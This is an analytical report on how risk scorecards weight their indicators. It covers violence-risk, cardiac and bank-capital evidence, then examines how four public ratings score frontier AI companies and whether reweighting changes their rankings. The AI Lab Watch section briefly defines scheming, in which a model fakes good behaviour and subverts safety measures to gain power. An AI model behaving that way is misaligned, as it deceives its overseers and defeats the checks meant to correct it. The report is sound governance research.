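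*Actuarial Assessment of Violence Risk* (Grann and Långström, 2007) offers a more direct comparison, based on 404 violent offenders in Sweden who had undergone forensic psychiatric examination. It used ten established risk factors, such as previous violence and substance use, to predict new convictions for violence, and compared an unweighted score with four weighting methods: Nuffield's method, which awards points according to how far the reoffending rate of people with a trait departs from the average; logistic regression on each factor separately; logistic regression on all the factors together; and a neural network. The simpler methods predicted no better than the unweighted score, and the more complex ones lost accuracy on new cases.

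The outcome in that study is uncommon but not rare. In a comparable Swedish group of 202 violent offenders with schizophrenia, 21% had a new conviction for violence within an average of 51 months. At that rate, about 85 of 404 people would be reconvicted, or eight or nine per risk factor. Grann and Långström suggest that weighting helped so little because few of the factors are actual causes of violence. If so, weighting might not have helped much even with more reconvictions.

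An earlier Swedish study supports the same conclusion. Grann, Belfrage and Tengstrom (2000), in *Actuarial Assessment of Risk for Violence*, found that a ten-item scale of offenders' histories predicted violent reconviction within two years better than the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, whose items carry weights fitted to Canadian offenders. The scale did better both for offenders with personality disorders and for those with schizophrenia. But the two instruments contain different items, so the weights may not explain the difference.

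*HCR-20 Violence Risk Assessment Scheme* (Douglas, Guy and colleagues, 2008) lists an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.66 to 0.71 for the ten-item scale in the Swedish sample. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Douglas and colleagues prefer AUC to correlation for uncommon outcomes because correlations shrink as the outcome's rate moves away from 50%.

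The correlation shrinks a lot when the outcome is rare. Suppose the people who reoffend score one standard deviation higher, on average, than those who don't, and scores in both groups are normally distributed. The AUC is 0.76 however many people reoffend, but the correlation is 0.45 if half of them do and only 0.10 if 1% do. A scorecard can therefore rank people fairly well despite a low correlation with a rare outcome, and we can't use the figures in Dawes's table to judge what to expect for catastrophes.

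Doctors use the Revised Cardiac Risk Index to estimate the risk of a rare outcome, heart complications after operations that don't involve the heart. The index gives one point for each of six risk factors, including a history of heart failure, poor kidney function and a high-risk type of operation. Roshanov, Walsh and colleagues (2017) report in *External validation of the Revised Cardiac Risk Index* that 59 of the 4,315 patients in the original group (1.4%) had a heart attack, a cardiac arrest or a fatal heart complication. A review, *Tools and scores for general and cardiovascular perioperative risk assessment*, gives the risks under the index's original definition of heart complications, which also counted fluid in the lungs and a severe disturbance of heart rhythm.

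| Points | Risk, narrower definition (%) | Risk, original definition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 3 or more | 5.4 | 11 |

The risk rises with every point under both definitions, so an equal-weight score can rank cases by their risk of a rare outcome. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 2.8% to 7.9% for the highest-scoring group under the narrower definition. The six factors also suit equal weighting unusually well. Each multiplies the odds of a complication by between 1.9 and 3.0, so the largest regression weight, which is the logarithm of that multiplier, is only 1.7 times the smallest.

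However, the index's designers knew which factors to include because they had records of patients who had suffered complications. They could check whether each factor predicted complications, and in which direction, before giving it a point, a step that AI scorecards lack.

Later studies show how the index can fail. *Revised cardiac risk index in predicting cardiovascular complications* examined 5,094 operations on people who were on dialysis or had a kidney transplant. Major complications followed 153 of the operations (3.0%), and the index was a poor predictor of which ones. This may be partly because everyone on dialysis has failing kidneys, so the kidney point can't separate these patients from each other. Frontier AI companies are also a select group. A point for having a safety team can't separate nine companies that all have one, though it might separate careful firms from careless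 ones across the whole software industry.

A missing indicator can matter more than the weights. The cardiac index ignores age, and no reweighting of its six factors would show a doctor the difference age makes. In *Risk of age older than 65 years for 30-day cardiac complication*, which covers about 200,000 patients, people with no more than one point had a complication rate of 0.3% if they were under 65 and 1.1% if they were older.

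### A bankruptcy study with no rarity in it

Dawes cites another financial study that seems relevant, Libby's 1976 experiment on bankruptcy. Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which would go bankrupt within three years. The officers averaged about 74% correct. Dawes points out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, got about 80% correct, and that only nine officers beat it. Fitted models got about 78% correct on new cases, which in a sample of 60 is about one firm fewer than the single ratio.

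But Libby had chosen the sample so that exactly 30 of the firms failed. This made the experiment efficient, because it gave as many failures as possible for a given number of firms, but it removed the difficulty of predicting rare failures. Suppose the ratio is right about 80% of failing firms and 80% of surviving ones, and that only one firm in 100 fails. Among 10,000 firms, it would flag 80 of the 100 failures and 1,980 of the 9,900 survivors. Fewer than 4% of the flagged firms would fail, compared with 80% in a sample like Libby's. The percentage of correct answers also stops being a useful measure, because someone who called every firm solvent would be right 99% of the time.

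### Order without probability

A total of two points on the cardiac index means a risk of 2.4% under one definition of a complication and 7% under the other, but the groups rank in the same order under both. Any sum of points can rank risks without showing how large they are. If every company's risk were ten times higher, the scorecards, the ranking and the AUC could all stay the same.

Turning points into probabilities is called calibration. A score is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns a 5% risk, about 5% have the outcome. The usual way to calibrate an equal-weight sum is to fit

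log odds of the outcome = a + b × points,

where a sets the overall level of risk and b sets how fast it rises with each point. Roshanov and colleagues planned to re-estimate the slope b for the cardiac index with data from a large international study, while leaving each factor worth one point. This keeps the advantage of equal weights, because two numbers need far fewer events than 37 do.

Estimating a and b still requires some events. With none, the best-fitting a goes to minus infinity, which means an estimated risk of zero, and b could be anything. A scorecard could therefore rank Alder above Cedar correctly without showing whether Alder's risk is one in 100 or one in a million.

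### The dangerous end of the ranking

Correlation and AUC are averages over all cases, and most cases are far from dangerous. For example, a scorecard might rank 1,000 AI models, ten of which are dangerous. It gives the worst scores to 50 harmless models, the next worst to the ten dangerous ones, and the best to the other 940 harmless ones. A dangerous model then scores worse than a harmless one in about 95% of pairs, which is an excellent AUC. But an inspector with time to check only the 50 worst-scoring models would find none of the dangerous ones.

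The flat maximum gives less protection here too, because the choice of weights can change which cases come under scrutiny even when it hardly affects average accuracy. In the earlier example with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weighted and equal-weight totals correlated at 0.91. If the indicators are normally distributed, only about 57% of the cases in the top 1% on one total are also in the top 1% on the other. With correlated indicators, the correlation between the totals rose to 0.98, but even then about a fifth of the top 1% differs.

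Aikman and colleagues found a similar split between the average and the extreme when they simulated losses on company loans, using bond defaults from 1920 to 2011. The simplest rule made a bank hold £8 of capital for every £100 lent, whoever the borrower was. The most complex rule estimated default rates from the previous five years, and its designers meant it to fall short only once in 1,000 years. On a typical portfolio, the simplest rule never left the bank short of capital. The most complex rule left it short about once in 100 years, though it also required less capital.

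The result was the opposite for the riskiest grade of loans. Losses on these loans exceeded capital in 30% of years under the flat rule and in 6.4% under the complex one, which required much more capital for them. The flat rule's failure barely affects the average because these loans make up only about 2% of large UK banks' company lending. The complex rule could be fitted to the riskiest loans because they default often. There is no data on the most dangerous AI cases, so this result doesn't justify using fitted weights for them in AI scorecards.

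An equal-weight sum can also hide a dangerous case, because good scores offset bad ones. The Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue in the crisis, had a leverage ratio of only 1.7% at the end of 2006 but looked healthy on two other indicators. Aikman and colleagues' decision tree flags UBS on the leverage ratio alone, whereas a regression or an equal-weight sum would weigh the good figures against the bad one and might give a weaker warning. However, the tree passed the American bank Wachovia, because none of the tree's indicators measured the large holdings of risky mortgages that contributed to the bank's downfall.

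### Distant and important outcomes

Dawes also gave a theoretical answer to the critics who wanted a long-range outcome, calling their objection an "argument from a vacuum". He reasoned that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict because more unforeseen things can intervene. Since experts already predict near-term outcomes less accurately than the formulas do, they could predict distant ones better only if the formulas lost accuracy faster than the experts did as the outcome became more remote. He saw no reason to expect that.

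This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to replace AI scorecards with unaided expert judgement, since experts have no record of predicting AI catastrophes either. But it only compares the two methods, and both could be useless. If a formula's correlation with the outcome fell from 0.4 to 0.02 and the judges' from 0.2 to 0.01, the formula would still predict better than the judges, but too weakly to rely on.

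No one has measured such a lead for AI scorecards either, so the claim that equal weights will predict AI catastrophes also lacks evidence.

There is even some reason to expect the faster decline that Dawes thought unlikely, because a scorecard's indicators stay fixed until someone revises them, while an expert can notice that a new kind of model has made one of them irrelevant. The builder can update the scorecard, but deciding what to change takes the same expert judgement as choosing the indicators did, and there is no record of catastrophes to check that judgement against.

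## How do today's ratings of AI companies turn evidence into a score?

Four public ratings score frontier AI companies, but there is no record of catastrophes to check the scores against. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, whose latest edition appeared in July 2026. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives its method and results. On his website AI Lab Watch (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman scores what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much developers disclose about their large general-purpose models.

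The weights in these ratings come from someone's judgement or from how the builders grouped the items. Nobody has fitted them to outcomes. The table gives the totals from three of the ratings, with a dash where a rating doesn't cover the company. The ratings use different scales, so figures can only be compared within a column.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI, December 2025 (%) | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 (%) |
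|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34 | 27 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20 | 21 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21 | 5 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | – | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 1 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | – |
| G42 | – | 24 | – |
| Microsoft | – | 18 | 3 |
| Amazon | – | 18 | – |
| NVIDIA | – | 16 | – |
| Magic | – | 11 | – |
| Naver | – | 10 | – |
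| Cohere | – | 8 | – |

### Grades from a panel

For the AI Safety Index, the institute's staff gather the evidence and outside experts grade it. The staff collected material up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, research papers, news reports and models' results on standard safety tests. They sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The staff then sorted all the evidence into grading sheets for 37 indicators in six domains.

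Seven experts in machine learning and AI governance read the sheets. They graded the domains closest to their expertise, giving each company one letter grade per domain. An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A− as 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the total.

The published letter grades don't quite reproduce the published scores. Anthropic's grades (C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+) average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The institute seems to round down to the next letter, since its table shows 2.66 as a C+, just below the 2.7 needed for a B−. For all nine companies, the average of the letter grades is lower than the published score. Averaging the letters would also put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, by 0.68 to 0.57, whereas Z.ai is ahead by 0.01 in the published scores.

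The institute averages six domains equally, which gives the indicators unequal weight because some domains have four and one has ten. The domains also have unequal influence on the ranking, because the companies' grades are further apart in some domains than in others and the institute doesn't standardise them. The standard deviations below come from the published letter grades.

| Domain | Indicators | Share of the total per indicator, if reviewers weighed them equally | Standard deviation of the nine grades |
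|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% | 1.08 |
| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% | 0.96 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4.2% | 0.98 |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4.2% | 0.61 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4.2% | 1.10 |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% | 1.01 |

Grades for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, vary the least between companies. Six of the nine companies got an F and none got more than a D+. Governance grades vary nearly twice as much, so they have nearly twice the influence on the ranking. This is odd for an index that singles out existential safety because the institute considers planning for it "a pressing need".

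Standardising the domains would remove the imbalance, but it would also magnify the small gap between a D+ and an F and make each company's score depend on the others in the group, as happened when Dogwood joined the invented companies. The institute's reviewers grade against absolute standards, so adding a tenth company would leave the other nine scores unchanged. Absolute grading suits an index meant to show whether any company is doing well enough. For predicting which company is the most dangerous, however, the method lacks standardisation, which Dawes thought essential to equal weighting.

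### Discretion inside the domains

The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. A reviewer who grades current harms has to turn nine indicators, ranging from test results to user privacy and military contracts, into a single letter. The index therefore relies on holistic judgement within each domain, though it adds up the domain scores mechanically. The institute's staff choose and code most of the information, leaving the experts to combine it, which Dawes found experts do badly.

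The institute defends this by saying that expert reviewers can emphasise whatever they consider most critical. The grading sheets list relevant parts of the EU's code of practice and of US state laws only as background, and the institute encourages reviewers to use their own judgement.

The institute's most concrete argument is about comparing American and Chinese companies. American companies often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies more often face draft laws and government standards that aren't yet in force. The institute says it isn't obvious which a company is more likely to follow, so it summarises the Chinese rules and lets reviewers draw their own conclusions. With a fixed formula, it would have to decide in advance how many points a draft standard is worth.

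This is a good reason to have experts interpret the evidence, but they don't also need to weigh it. Reviewers could use what they know about Chinese law to grade a company on each indicator, and a spreadsheet could add up the grades. The main drawback would be the extra time, because grading nine companies on 37 indicators takes 333 grades, while grading them on six domains takes 54.

The institute acknowledges a tension between discretion and consistency, and its summary of the reviews contains an example. Military use of AI is an indicator for all nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed their bans on military use, and xAI had committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints". But the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. They may have considered it for the others without writing it down. A formula would have given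 it the same weight for every company.

Discretion also lets reviewers consider facts in combination. For example, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Adding up indicator scores would capture much of this too, because a company's whistleblowing record is a separate indicator.

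The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers' implicit weights differ. Averaging several reviewers' grades should cancel some of their inconsistencies, but not any bias they share.

### Sixty-five criteria for written commitments

SaferAI's researchers check each company's safety framework against 65 criteria in four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and each has a checklist. For one criterion, the researchers check whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological and chemical risks.

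The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. Stelling and colleagues explain that the steps are smaller at the ends because distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than separating two middling answers. One researcher gave the initial scores for three dimensions and another did so for governance. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The twelve companies required 780 scores, and SaferAI publishes its reasons for each one.

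The four dimensions count equally, so Anthropic's 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% average out at its total of 34%. Within each dimension, SaferAI sets the weights by its own assessment of what matters for managing risk. The weights are nested, and a criterion's share of the total is the product of all the weights above it. A July 2025 score sheet on the Future of Life Institute (2025) website shows how this worked for two criteria:

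- coverage of known risks: 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5% of the total
- outside testers' expertise in finding unknown hazards: 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.5%

With equal weights, each of the 65 criteria would count for 1.5%. Under SaferAI's weights, one criterion counted about ten times as much as another.

Some parts of SaferAI's score aren't weighted sums. If a company can reach the same goal in two ways, such as robust testing by its own staff or by outsiders, SaferAI may take the higher of the two scores. This avoids penalising the company for skipping a step it doesn't need.

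SaferAI scores what companies promise. It gives 0% for anything a framework doesn't mention, and scores "we may consider" lower than "we will". Its 2024 edition covered all public documents, but SaferAI later narrowed the scope, partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could have favoured larger companies.

The narrower scope makes the scoring more consistent but less reflective of what companies actually do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Conversely, a company with good internal practices but a thin document would score too low. Companies also get credit for having a process regardless of its quality, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold that is far too high.

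The low totals partly reflect the demanding standard. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve has written for each criterion would still score only 54%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. It would have been better for an outside scorer to rate G42, though SaferAI's involvement doesn't show that the score is wrong.

The totals are also out of date. They cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026.

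In its safety frameworks domain, the institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions as the four indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers assign the grades. For the five companies that both organizations score on a published framework, the two rankings match except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places.

### One person's scorecard

AI Lab Watch groups its criteria into seven categories and gives each category a weight. This is how Anthropic's total came about in July 2025:

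| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **27** |

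Anthropic scored almost nothing for preventing scheming, in which a model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power. It also scored little for security or misuse, but still came first because risk assessment and research supplied more than three quarters of its points. The total doesn't show this imbalance, as with any scoring rule that lets high scores in some areas make up for low scores in others.

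AI Lab Watch weights each category by how important it is for safety and how much signal its criteria provide. This is sensible, because a regression would also give less weight to a noisy measure of something important. But a regression estimates both from data, while AI Lab Watch describes its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls".

When Stein-Perlman launched the current version of his site, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and that more conservative alternatives would fail to convey a lot of real information. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and got no answer. SaferAI's scale does define each level in words.

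Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, after changing several category scores by a few points. The ranking is therefore more than a year old and does not cover newer models or policies. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's record of companies' safety research as evidence for its existential safety domain, and adds later papers itself.

### A point for each disclosure

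The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest of the four to a plain equal-weight sum. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the original version as a 100-point index of 100 aspects of transparency, with one point for each. The third edition, from 2025, has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. Most measure whether a company discloses a particular fact, such as the energy used in training.

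The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked companies to report on their own practices, and seven of the 13 did. The researchers compiled the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. They used AI agents to find material they might have missed, and manually checked everything the agents found. They also gave companies the chance to clarify their practices and disclose more.

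IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 41. Wan and colleagues divide the companies into three groups:

- IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, with an average of 78
- Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, with an average of 36
- Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, with an average of 15

With one point per indicator, a topic's weight depends on how many indicators the builders write for it. Training data has 20, the model's risks have five, and whistleblower protection has one, or 1% of the total. In the AI Safety Index, three of the four governance indicators cover whistleblowing. If reviewers weighed those four equally, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the total. Both teams could therefore say they treat their items or domains equally, even though one gives whistleblowing about twelve times as much weight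 as the other.

Some indicators also have no effect on the ranking. For example, no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so every company misses that point.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reversal of earlier progress. But part of the fall may come from changes in how the index is scored. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. Also, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

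Companies that write their own reports score higher. More open companies may be more willing to write one, but the report itself also helps their score. In 2024, companies could publish new facts through their reports, and they did so for 16.6 indicators on average. Companies also stopped disclosing some information. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

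A transparency score also doesn't measure safety, because a company gets the point for disclosing its risk thresholds no matter how lax they are. IBM's 95 means outsiders can learn a great deal about its models, which would help them judge the risk but doesn't show that the risk is low.

### The methods compared

| Rating | What it measures | Who scores | Weights | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
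| AI Safety Index | A mixture of practice, published commitments, disclosure and model test results | Seven outside experts | Equal across six domains, implicit within them | Each reviewer decides how to treat it |
| SaferAI | Published commitments | Four of its researchers | Equal across four dimensions, chosen within them | 0% for anything the framework omits |
| AI Lab Watch | Practice, as far as public information shows it | One person | Chosen, from 27% down to 6% | Leaves out some things that are hard to measure |
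| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | The research team, after exchanges with companies | Equal for each indicator, implicit for each topic | No point |

The meaning of a low score depends on how a rating treats missing information. A zero in the transparency index is easy to interpret because the index measures what companies disclose. Similarly, SaferAI's zeros are reasonable because its researchers chose practices that they think companies should document publicly.

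The AI Safety Index is harder to interpret because it is supposed to cover actual practice. The Future of Life Institute says it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F for governance. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Alibaba Cloud got a D−, even though the reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower. There may be good reasons for grading Alibaba Cloud higher, but the published account doesn't give them.

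Answering the institute's survey can help a company because it counts as one of the ten information-sharing indicators and because the answers provide evidence for other indicators. For example, Meta and Google DeepMind have not published whistleblowing policies, but reviewers could credit them for policy details that came partly from the survey.

All four ratings therefore reward openness to some degree. This does little damage if open companies tend to be safer, but otherwise the ratings could agree with one another and all be wrong in the same way. Agreement between the AI Safety Index and the other two safety ratings is even weaker evidence that they are right, because the institute borrows indicators and evidence from SaferAI and research records from AI Lab Watch.

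## Would different weights, items or raters change the ranking?

Weights don't affect every comparison, as the dispute over the Denver police's ammunition shows. Dawes used it as an example of what equal weights can do. In 1974 the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they expected to stop an armed suspect more reliably. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that these bullets caused far worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on their chances of stopping someone from shooting back, causing serious injury and harming bystanders.

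The researchers added the three ratings with equal weight. Dawes mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets were undominated, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm and better on one of them. Any sensible weighting would therefore have picked one of the eight.

This suggests that Dawes gave equal weights too much credit for settling the dispute. The winning bullet was better than the standard one on all three properties, so people who disagreed about the weights could still agree to switch. Equal weights only helped to choose among the eight, and even there they weren't equal in effect. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depend on how deeply a bullet penetrates, so counting them separately gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power.

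### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

We can run the same check on the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index, which includes a letter grade for each domain.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
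| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The institute seems to round its scores down to the next letter grade. If so, a company with a higher grade always has a higher score, but two companies with the same grade can differ by up to 0.4 points, or 0.7 if both have an F.

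Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than each of the other six companies in all six domains, so no set of positive weights can rank any of the six above any of the three. This fixes the order of 18 of the 36 pairs of companies, and the gap between the two groups is the most secure finding in the index.

Judged by their letter grades, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also rank in that order under any positive weights, because OpenAI's grade equals or beats Google DeepMind's in every domain. The two companies have the same letter in current harms and in information sharing, so rounding could hide a Google DeepMind lead of less than 0.3 points in one of these domains. Given the published totals, that domain's weight would have to rise from 16.7% to at least 56% to put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, if the other five domains shared the rest equally.

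Anthropic would also stay first as long as risk assessment had less than 57% of the weight. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI leads in that domain and Anthropic leads in the other five. The two companies have the same letter grade in risk assessment, so OpenAI's lead there must be under 0.4 points.

Rounded grades can mislead, as they do for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai has the higher published total, 0.88 to 0.87, even though Alibaba Cloud has the same letter in five domains and a better one in governance. Z.ai must therefore have a higher unrounded score in at least one of the five domains where their letters match. Their order is close to arbitrary. If Alibaba Cloud's unrounded lead in governance is 0.3 points, raising that domain's weight to 20% would put it ahead.

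For five other pairs of companies, the order depends on the weights, because each company has a higher letter grade than the other in at least one domain. The table shows how much weight a single domain would need to reverse each order, calculated from the letter grades with the remaining weight split equally among the other five domains.

| Higher total | Lower total | Domain that favours the lower company | Weight needed to reverse the order |
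|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Z.ai | Current harms | 44% |
| Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Current harms | 39% |
| Alibaba Cloud | xAI | Risk assessment | 38% |
| xAI | DeepSeek | Current harms | 36% |
| Z.ai | xAI | Risk assessment | 29% |

The unrounded scores would change these figures somewhat, but the published totals imply that reversing any of the five orders would still require a weight of at least about 29% on one domain, well above its present weight.

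Removing a domain can change the ranking more than changing its weight. Without the current harms domain, where xAI has an F and the two companies just above it have a C−, xAI would rise from seventh place to fifth on the letter grades. The published totals imply that xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would then be almost level, with scores between 0.64 and 0.78. This domain's indicators are also unsettled. The institute added two this year, on major safety incidents and military use, and left the other domains' indicators unchanged.

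### Stated and effective weights

Besides its stated weight, an indicator's influence on a ranking depends on how much its scores vary and how closely they follow the other indicators. Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli examined this problem in *Ratings and Rankings*, published in 2013. They measure an indicator's importance by how much, on average, the variance of the total would shrink if that indicator were held fixed:

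importance = variance of the average total at each value of the indicator / variance of the total.

When the total rises in a straight line with the indicator, this measure equals the squared correlation between the two. Overlapping indicators can all have high importance on this measure, so the figures don't add up to 100%. The covariance between a domain's weighted score and the total, divided by the variance of the total, does add up to 100% across domains. The table gives both measures for the AI Safety Index, based on the letter grades.

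| Domain | Stated weight | Share of the variation in totals | Squared correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 16.7% | 18.9% | 0.89 |
| Current harms | 16.7% | 14.6% | 0.67 |
| Safety frameworks | 16.7% | 17.5% | 0.92 |
| Existential safety | 16.7% | 10.7% | 0.90 |
| Governance | 16.7% | 19.8% | 0.94 |
| Information sharing | 16.7% | 18.5% | 0.98 |

Existential safety has the smallest share because its grades vary little. The 0.98 for information sharing is more worrying. Those grades alone reproduce the published ranking of all nine companies, apart from ties. This may be because safer companies are also more open. It would also happen if reviewers could see little besides openness, since companies that publish more give them more to credit in every other domain.

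The high correlations also explain why reweighting has so little effect. The average correlation between the six domains is 0.85, and equal and unequal weights give similar totals when indicators are that closely related. For example, if current harms had a weight of 6, information sharing 5, safety frameworks 4, existential safety 3, governance 2 and risk assessment 1, the new total would have a correlation of 0.99 with the equal-weight total. The order based on the letter grades wouldn't change.

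### Reweighting the other two safety ratings

SaferAI's four dimensions are less closely related, so weights matter more. Stelling and colleagues give these scores for the top five companies:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
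| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |

Among the 66 possible pairs of the twelve companies, one company dominates the other in 33. At least one of Anthropic and OpenAI dominates each of the other ten companies, so one of these two must come first under any positive weights. Anthropic leads by a point with governance at its present weight of 25%, but OpenAI would lead if governance counted for less than 19% and the other dimensions shared the rest. Few people could confidently defend a weight of 25% over one of 18%.

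Meta and Google DeepMind can also swap places. Google DeepMind scores higher only on risk treatment, but a weight of about a third on that dimension would be enough to move it above Meta.

However, an order can be robust even without dominance. xAI scores 16% overall and Cohere 8%, but xAI doesn't dominate Cohere because it scores lower on risk treatment (5% against 12%). Risk treatment would need about two thirds of the total weight to put Cohere ahead. It therefore helps to calculate how far the weights must move to change the order, as well as whether they can change it.

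On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind outscores Meta in all seven categories, so no reweighting could put Meta ahead. Google DeepMind outscores Anthropic on planning, by 26% to 14%, but planning's weight would have to rise from 6% to more than a third of the total for Google DeepMind to rank first overall.

### Why raters disagree about Meta

SaferAI scores Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch scores Meta at 5% and Google DeepMind at 20%, and they attribute the difference between the raters to what each rating covers. SaferAI considers only the commitments in a company's safety framework. Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios and gives more detail on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also count safety research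 and the documents that companies publish with their models, which raises Google DeepMind's score.

This sort of disagreement is much better documented in ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six such ratings in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

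They sorted the raters' indicators into common categories, reconstructed each rater's weights and split the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement accounted for 56%. This is when raters assess the same category but use different indicators or reach different judgements.
- Scope accounted for 38%. This is when one rater includes a category that another leaves out.
- Weights accounted for 6%.

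If AI ratings are similar, the debate over equal weights is mostly about the smallest source of disagreement. They may not be similar, because they cover fewer companies and are at an earlier stage. But the reweighting above fits the pattern, since plausible changes in weights moved only companies whose scores were already close.

Differences in scope explain some of the disagreement about Meta, but probably not all of it. The safety frameworks domain of the Future of Life Institute's index covers the same four dimensions as SaferAI. In December 2025 the institute gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ in that domain and Meta a D+. No weighting of SaferAI's dimension scores would put Google DeepMind ahead of Anthropic, and Google DeepMind beats Meta only on risk treatment, by seven points. Changing the weights could therefore hardly turn those scores into the institute's grades.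 There must also be a difference in measurement, with the institute's reviewers judging the frameworks differently.

SaferAI's own scores have also changed. A July 2025 score sheet on the Future of Life Institute's website gives Meta 33% for risk identification and Google DeepMind 17%, while the December study gives them 23% and 22%. Some of the changes over this period reflect new documents. For example, xAI published the final version of its framework in August, and its score rose from 5% to 22%. Still, a 16-point lead that shrinks to one point in five months is a weak basis for ranking two companies.

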